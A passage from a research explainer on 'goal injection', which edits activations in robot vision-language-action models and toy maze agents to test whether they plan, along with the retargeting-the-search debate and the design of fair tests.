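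Patching that last token didn't work either. Patching it in layer 16 moved the first number in the movement command 95% of the way toward the other task, but moved the remaining numbers at most 4%. The model generates the numbers one at a time and can still use the unedited instruction for each later one, so the arm received a command that mixed the two tasks.

Srivastava and Aqlan could redirect the arm from these deeper layers only by also overwriting every action token, which worked in 7 of 18 rollouts at layer 16 and 15 of 18 at layer 24. The replacement activations came from running the model on the same image with the other instruction, so this patch largely copies a finished decision. The edit at layer 8 is a better candidate for a change of goal, because the model still has to turn that edit into movements.

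In π0.5, patching stops working at earlier layers. Patching only the goal word worked through layer 6 when the word named a location, but only through layer 2 when it named an object. When Perales Valdes and Garg also patched the rest of the instruction and the camera image tokens, they could change the task through layer 13. By the middle layers, the model seems to have copied information about the goal from the instruction to the image tokens.

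The most successful π0.5 edits are therefore the ones closest to the input. Changing "stove" to "wooden cabinet" just after the first layer is much like changing the word in the instruction. The same concern applies to language models when researchers edit the word that sets the rhyme.

### Why a memorized pairing would pass

Both models had trained on the old task and the new one. When Perales Valdes and Garg gave π0.5 the other instruction without editing its activations, it completed the other task in at least 19 of 20 rollouts. A lookup table with one row for "the bowl on the stove" and another for "the bowl on the cabinet" could pass the editing test, since the edit would only have to select the second row. The argument that a lookup table would lack the needed row therefore doesn't apply here. The equivalent in the toy maze would be training with the tile in each of the top corners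 and then switching the represented goal from one corner to the other.

The arm's success is still evidence that the researchers found something that influences the choice of task, but it doesn't show what that is. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that part of it is a stored movement toward fixed coordinates. Grant, Zhao and Wang recorded activations from π0.5's action expert throughout one task, then wrote them into two of its last layers while the model was processing a different scene. The arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

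They repeated the experiment on a real arm, but moved the object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on empty air. Without the injected activations, it went to the object's new position.

This is weaker evidence about goals than it seems, because an edit so late in the network, repeated at every step, comes close to replaying the recorded movements. The edit would send the arm to the old position even if earlier layers represented the goal as "the plush toy", wherever the toy was.

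In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) made an earlier edit, replacing the information that π0.5's action expert receives from the vision-language network with a version computed from another task's instruction and opening image. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 controls, but it never completed the other task. The edit also replaced the model's live view of the scene with that opening image, which might explain the failures even if the goal had changed.

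### Blending two tasks into a new one

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) came closer to testing an untrained goal. The π0 model had been trained on two tasks, moving cream cheese into a bowl and moving the bowl onto a cabinet. It had never been trained to move the cream cheese onto the cabinet, and it couldn't do so when instructed.

Li first computed a *text latent* for each trained task, which is an average of the activations at the instruction's tokens. To get one, Li ran the model on 20 demonstrations of the task and recorded these activations in every layer but the last, at every time step. In symbols,

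T = (1 / N) × Σ h(i),

where h(i) is the set of activations recorded at step i, and the sum covers all N steps of the 20 demonstrations.

These averages contain much of what the model needs to identify a task. When given spaces instead of the instruction, π0 completed 16% to 28% of the trained tasks, depending on the group. Adding the matching text latent raised the success rate to between 81% and 94%.

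To combine two tasks, Li gave the model the instruction for the new task and changed the activations at its tokens as the robot worked. If T₁ and T₂ are the text latents for the two trained tasks, the edit at step i simplifies to

h′(i) = h(i) + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂), with α = i/λ.

Here λ sets the length of the transition, and α stays at 1 once it gets there. If λ is 20, the edit changes as follows:

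| Step | α | What the edit adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | T₁ − T₂ |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × (T₁ − T₂) |
| 10 | 0.5 | nothing |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.5 × (T₂ − T₁) |
| 20 | 1 | T₂ − T₁ |

The edit first strengthens the cream cheese task and suppresses the cabinet task. It fades to zero halfway through, then strengthens the cabinet task and suppresses the cream cheese task. The robot picks up the cream cheese while the first task dominates and takes it to the cabinet as the second becomes dominant.

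Li built 20 new tasks from parts the robot had trained on and ran each task ten times. For most of these tasks, the robot had trained on reaching both the pickup point and the destination, but not on going from one to the other.

| What the model received | Success on the 20 new tasks |
|---|---|
| Instruction for the new task | 9% |
| Instruction for the first trained task, then for the second | 69% |
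| Instruction for the new task, with blending | 83% |
| Blank instruction, with blending | 25% |

### The schedule supplies the order

A planner given the goal "cream cheese on the cabinet" would have to work out that it must pick up the cream cheese before going to the cabinet. In this experiment, Li made that decision by choosing the two trained tasks, ordering them, and setting how quickly one gave way to the other. For "put the wine bottle in the bowl", Li shortened the transition by hand because the bottle stands close to the bowl, so the robot had to switch tasks sooner.

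The model succeeded 69% of the time when it received one familiar instruction and then, at a fixed time, another, with no edit to its activations. It succeeded 9% of the time with the plain instruction, which stated the end result and left the order to the model. Switching between familiar instructions therefore accounts for 60 of the 74 percentage points between the plain instruction and blending.

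Blending helped beyond a well-timed change of instructions, but the prompt also contributed, since success fell to 25% when the instruction was blank. This affects whether the 83% counts as goal injection. A strict test would keep the old goal in the input, whereas here the input specified the new goal throughout and the edit helped the model act on it. The blank-instruction version is a purer test of what the text latents can do.

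At the changeover, the arm was holding cream cheese in a position that appeared in no demonstration of the cabinet task, and the model still had to continue from there. This is a form of stitching, and not every model could do it. With the same timed change of instructions, an improved version of OpenVLA completed none of the new tasks, and another model, UniVLA, completed 2%. But a policy could continue a familiar task from an unfamiliar position by ordinary generalization, without comparing possible courses of action.

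The blend could also fail to suppress an old task. When the new task was to take the bowl next to the plate and put it on the stove, the robot failed all ten attempts. It kept putting the bowl on the plate, as in training.

### Objects or places?

Some of Li's results suggest that π0 represents "the wine bottle" as the place where the wine bottle stood in training. Li put orange juice in the wine bottle's usual spot and moved the bottle to where the cream cheese had been. Li wanted the robot to put the juice on the stove, but the edit used the text latent and word embeddings of a wine bottle task for the pickup. The robot picked up the juice, even though the bottle was within reach. In four tasks with rearranged objects like this, it succeeded 85% of the time.

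In LIBERO-Object, the target is always either in the center or at the top right. Li gave π0 the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" whenever the target was in the center and "pick up the alphabet soup" whenever it was at the top right. π0 still scored 94%, even though most of these instructions were wrong. When Li moved the targets to other places, π0 and three other models failed every time. The arm went to the target's old location and put whatever it found there in the basket.

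So a text latent may partly encode a destination that the robot has reached many times. Blending two latents would then send the robot to one familiar place and then the other, and it could complete a new combination without representing the new goal as a whole.

Chen and colleagues found a more flexible version of this in π0.5. When they moved a target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the object in the trained target's usual position instead of the one named in the instruction, in all nine tests. The model seems to choose its target partly from memory and then use vision to adjust the movement, rather than just replaying coordinates.

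### New combinations without an edit

Srivastava and Aqlan gave OpenVLA plain instructions for new combinations, without supplying the steps. In five of 24 rollouts, it carried out a similar task from its training instead. For example, it put the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese.

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, measured this in four released models. They tested six trained pairs of object and destination from LIBERO-Goal and five new pairs made from the same parts, with 150 trials per pair. Average success was between 88.8% and 97.4% on the trained pairs, but only between 2.0% and 50.9% on the new ones. They also recorded what the robot did in each trial with a new pair:

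| Model | New task | Trained task with the same object | Trained task with the same destination | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 33.2% |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens, and GR00T is NVIDIA's robot model. When a robot completed the wrong task, that task was nearly always one from training that matched half the instruction. In one trial, π0.5 was asked to put the wine bottle on the stove but put it on the rack, as it had in training. A system that retrieved the most similar memorized pairing would make errors like these.

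The 50.9% for π0.5 is harder to explain with a table, because no demonstration covered those tasks. But its success varied widely between tasks. It put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet 79% of the time, but on the stove only 22% of the time. A general procedure for combining any object with any destination should not vary so much unless one of the movements is much harder. Neither the object nor the destination seems to be the difficulty, since the cream cheese is the same in both tasks and π0.5 put the bowl on the stove 97% of the time.

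A lack of skills doesn't seem to be the main reason these models fail at new tasks. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one element of a trained LIBERO task at a time, such as the object or the destination. Success for π0.5 fell from 94% to 39%. The models often went to the wrong place, but could still handle the object if a separate program brought the arm to the right one. Adding this program raised success by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation. A successful goal edit would have to do roughly what this program does, which is supply the correct target, but from inside the model.

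Further training also helps. Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, used Li's blending to generate demonstrations of new combinations, kept the successful ones, and trained π0.5 on them. The model's success on two sets of new combinations rose from 35.5% to 88.2% and from 46.6% to 95.6%, without further editing. But the model had now been trained on these combinations, so the higher scores don't show whether it can plan for a new goal.

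Yang and colleagues got a similar improvement without complete demonstrations of the test tasks. Their demonstrations showed a robot putting each colored cube on the plate of the same color, but in the test it had to put cubes on plates of a different color. During training, they gave the model instructions for these mixed pairs and taught it each step from a demonstration of that step in another task. In simulation, π0.5's success rate on mixed pairs rose from 8.4% to 84.2%. On a real robot, successes rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 trials.

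The method assumes that the right action now never depends on later steps. If the instruction is "pick up the blue cube and place it on the green plate", the robot should reach for the cube the same way whichever plate comes next. The assumption suits these tasks, but that also means they don't require planning, because the robot can handle each step separately, much as the Craftax agent could make a torch through a chain of reflexes. A task would be a better test of planning if the destination affected the first move, for example if the robot could fit a mug onto a low shelf only by gripping it from the side.

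### Goals with no trained instruction

All of these edits used activations from trained instructions, so they could only select or combine trained tasks. A researcher might instead be able to set the target's location directly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that three directions in the activations of the robot model MolmoBot encode the target object's position in space. A linear probe could recover the position to within the width of the gripper. Setting the values along those directions to a point where no target had ever been would give the model a new location for a familiar target.

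The study didn't try this, but its edits to another quantity show a possible problem. When the researchers changed the activations that encode the angle of the robot's wrist, the wrist turned in the opposite direction. When they maintained the edit, it turned by about as much as they had written in, or slightly more. The model moved the wrist as though correcting for the false angle. In the study's terms, the edit changed a belief about the robot's state rather than a command. Editing the target's position could likewise create a false belief about where the object is. The arm would then go to the new place for the same reason it would if someone had moved the object there, as with the cheese in the maze.

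A new kind of goal would be even harder to add by editing activations. Srivastava and Aqlan gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". None of its ten LIBERO-Goal training instructions contained a negation. The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts and completed no task in the other 25. A probe could detect the word "not" perfectly in layer 4, so the model encoded the word, but it had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. A researcher can't inject the internal state that makes the model avoid the stove if the model has no such state.

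## What does a failed test show, and how should the test be run?

Many of the edits described so far failed, but that doesn't prove the systems don't plan. A system can plan and still fail this test, either because it plans well only for the goals it was trained on or because the edit never gave it the new goal.

### Retargeting the search

The Craftax experiments are based on "retargeting the search", which John Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal assumes that the system has a search process that accepts different goals and an internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. A researcher would find both and set the concept as the goal of the search. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) still had this as its final step.

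Goal injection tests the assumption about search. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on that goal. The process doesn't have to generate whole plans and compare them, so this definition is looser than the one Bush and colleagues use for planning. For example, someone planning a shopping trip might first find a free hour, because time is scarce, and then pick a nearby shop.

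Wentworth gives three reasons to expect training to produce such a process:

- **Reuse on subproblems.** To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to first find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A search that accepts any destination can handle both, so even a system with one final goal benefits from a search that accepts many.
- **Compactness.** Training tends to find solutions that need fewer parameters, because more settings of the network's weights produce them. If the tasks vary enough, one general search takes less room than many special routines.
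- **Shared shortcuts.** Efficient search needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. Wentworth argues that these depend more on the environment than on the goal. A person with little free time should look for a free hour first, whether they are planning a meeting or a trip to the movies.

### Shortcuts that fit only one goal

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, arguing that search takes a lot of compute and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A network might consider ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would go into choosing which plans to consider, and changing the goal might not change that choice.

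Shah's example was A*, the shortest-path algorithm. A* gives each square n a score,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is a heuristic that estimates how many remain. It always examines the square with the lowest score next. Shah pointed out that to redirect an A* search, a researcher has to change the heuristic as well as the goal.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of an empty 21×21 room. Its usual goal is ten squares to the right, and the heuristic h counts the steps to that square. A* examines 11 squares, including the start and the goal. A researcher then moves the goal to ten squares to the left of the agent's starting point, but h still counts the steps to the old goal. Squares on the right keep getting better scores, so A* examines at least 290 squares before it reaches the new goal. If the agent has time to examine only 100, it will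 find the old goal and miss the new one, even though it searches in the same way for both.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate its heuristics from the goal. For example, a system can easily work out the distance to any goal in a maze if it ignores the walls. In the empty room, h would then count the steps to the new goal, and A* would again examine 11 squares.

Shah then distinguished two kinds of system. The first calls a search routine to solve each subproblem, so it has to pass the routine many different goals. The second is a single search with one permanent goal, and Shah asked why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had roughly the first kind in mind, and wanted to change only the "outermost call", which sets the overall goal. Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly work this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would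 fail, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller role.

This part of the exchange suggests that the test could also go wrong if the edit changes an inner call. The agent might then set off toward the new square but return to its old goal, because the edit changed only a step on the way to that goal.

Mark Xu gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized heuristics for winning (also in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*). A programmer could give the search a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, but the heuristics would no longer help. Xu thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process. Daniel Kokotajlo responded that large networks trained on diverse data seem to learn more general techniques.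 Xu still expected specialized heuristics to make a large difference to speed.

Shah also doubted that a researcher who could edit an adult's brain could easily give that person a new goal. Wentworth thought such an edit would basically work, but added that most people seem to rely on stored answers most of the time. If Shah is right, people would fail the test even though they can certainly plan.

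The debate doesn't settle how trained networks work, but it does mean that if a system fails the test even after a perfect edit, the failure is evidence only against *general-purpose* planning. The system may still plan for its trained goals. If the agent can use extra computation, as the Sokoban agent can, the researcher should also repeat the test with more time before each move, because an agent whose search is merely slow for the new goal should then improve.

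### When the edit is at fault

The network may store its target in several places, as the maze network seems to do with the cheese. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the effect of a partial edit in a small language model that reads movie reviews, using two reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. At an early layer, copying the activations for either word alone from one review into the other moved the model's answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

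A partial edit may not change the agent's moves. Suppose the network scores "right" 4 points above "left" at a fork when the tile is at R, and 4 points below it when the tile is at N. If the network has three equal copies of the target and the researcher changes one from R to N, the lead of "right" shrinks by a third of 8 points, or about 2.7. "Right" still leads by about 1.3, so the agent probably still goes right. Recording the probability of each move would reveal the partial effect.

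Other parts of the network may also compensate for the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components, which are normally inactive but become active when a researcher changes the usual ones.

An edit can also come too late, as it did in the deeper layers of the robot models. An agent with a memory might have finished its plan several moves before the edit. To check for these problems, the researcher can edit an earlier layer or make the edit before the agent has had time to plan.

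Finally, the system may have no code for the new goal, or the researcher may write in the wrong code. Wentworth expected that researchers would need experiments to find out which targets a system can express internally, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

### Activations the network never produces

An edit can put the network in a state that no input would cause. The test result, whether success or failure, may then be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

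Makelov and colleagues explain how such an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer of the toy agent has two activations. One is −1 when the tile is at R and +1 when it is at N, but no later layer uses it. The other is 0 in both cases, but a positive value would push the agent left. A researcher looking for a single direction that carries the goal chooses the diagonal between the two activations. Copying the value along that diagonal from the N run into the R run changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The agent then turns left, but only because the edit changed the second activation, which doesn't track the tile's location in unedited runs, so the result doesn't show that the researcher has found the agent's goal.

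Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in a language model, in a layer that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for the task. They expect the problem to be common, though others dispute this.

Steering vectors can also change a network's output by activating a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network that sorts inputs into classes. One of its units computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs 0 if the result is negative, as it does for every natural input. The average difference between classes B and A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which alone makes the network classify the input as A.

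Grant and colleagues then added a second input to represent the context. The edited network still answered "A" when the context value was below 0.75, but it answered "C" above that. Normally, the value would have to reach 1 to produce "C". A goal edit could fail in the same way in some mazes, even though the agent could find a route in all of them. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an edit in many contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their normal range.

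Distance from the normal range is a poor guide to whether an edit worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful edits depended on them. For a task about choosing "he" or "she", they compared the edits that depended on a planted pathway with other successful edits. On two standard measures of distance, the edits that used a planted pathway ranked as more unusual only 21% to 46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

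The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses a different measure of distance, which gave inconsistent results in Liu and Chen's tests. It flags activations that are unusually far from normal and classes them as harmful if the edit also has a substantial effect. This rule is a bad fit for goal injection because a successful goal edit is supposed to have a large effect.

Liu and Chen's own test reruns the edited model while keeping each unit after the edit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the edit's effect disappears, the effect depended on abnormal activity. The test was good at identifying edits that relied on planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

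When Liu and Chen tested models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar task, but only with edits designed to avoid the model's usual representation. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary edits, though the test can miss some of them.

### Two mazes for one goal

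Suppose the toy agent, which trained with the tile always in the top-right corner, is at S in the maze below. The tile is at R, and a researcher sets the agent's represented goal to N.

```
N  #  #  #  .  .  R
.  #  #  #  .  #  #
.  #  .  .  F  .  S
.  #  #  #  .  #  #
.  .  .  .  .  #  #
```

Before making the edit, the researcher should check the training record for any maze that rewarded or demonstrated reaching N, because an agent trained on such a maze could be recalling a stored answer instead of planning. The check should use the same coordinates as the network, because a new square in one maze can match a trained position in a maze of another size.

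Next, the researcher gives the agent the same goal as input by moving the tile to N in the picture. If the agent walks to N, it can find the route, so a later failure with the tile back at R suggests a bad edit rather than an inability to plan. If it goes to R anyway, it may be heading for the corner instead of the tile, or it may be unable to find N. In either case, a failed edit would be weak evidence about planning.

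It also gives a standard for how strong the effect should be. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that edits trained to have a large effect often move the answer more than changing the input does. In the movie review model, one learned direction in the final layer moved the answer three times as far as switching the whole review. They show that the effects of separate parts of a state add up approximately to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state moves the answer by 10 and copying one part moves it by 15, copying the rest must move it back by about 5. So an edit that has a larger effect than moving the tile is not stronger evidence that the researcher found the goal.

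The researcher then makes the edit and, in separate runs, adds random vectors of the same size at the same layer. If the random vectors also send the agent to N, perhaps any large disturbance stops it from going to R. Random vectors are unlikely to activate a hidden pathway that a carefully chosen edit would, so the researcher should also try Liu and Chen's test. The "ordinary" runs should include some with the tile visible at N, because an untrained goal may produce activations that never occurred in training, and these could be a normal response to that goal.

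Scoring should start at F, where the routes to R and N diverge. Both routes share the two moves before F, so counting those moves would give credit to an edit that had no effect. At F, the route to R goes up, the route to N goes down, and continuing left leads to a dead end.

N is above and to the left of F, but the route there is a detour that starts by going down. An agent that only steered toward N would go left into the dead end.

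An edit that happened to encode "down" would still pass. To rule this out, the researcher moves one wall, from the end of the middle corridor to the bottom corridor:

```
N  #  #  #  .  .  R
.  #  #  #  .  #  #
.  .  .  .  F  .  S
.  #  #  #  .  #  #
.  .  #  .  .  #  #
```

The correct turn at F is now left, while the route to R stays the same. The change is at least three squares from F, so the agent can't detect it from the squares next to the fork. It has to use information about where each corridor leads, which also makes the test hard for an agent with a stored successor table. These are the turns each explanation predicts:

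| Explanation | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| The edit had no effect | Up | Up |
| The edit encoded "down" | Down | Down |
| The agent heads straight for N | Left | Left |
| The agent finds a route to N | Down | Left |

An agent that picks one of the three exits at random would make both correct turns one time in nine. A policy that generalizes well could make them without planning.

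The researcher should repeat the pair of mazes with many untrained goals, because success with one goal doesn't show that the agent accepts a wide range of them. With ten goals, an agent that guesses would pass at least five pairs only about 0.3% of the time. The researcher should also report the results for each goal separately. If the failed goals are all on the side farthest from R, for example, a learned pull toward R may be overriding the new goal.

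If training used several goals, the researcher can also use the same method to switch the agent between two *trained* goals. If that switch fails too, the problem is probably the method. If it works, and the agent also reaches untrained goals when they appear in the picture, the edit probably doesn't encode those untrained goals correctly. The strongest evidence against general-purpose planning would be an agent that switches reliably between trained goals but fails on untrained ones, whether they are set by an edit or shown in the picture, even with extra time and in mazes no harder than those it can already solve.
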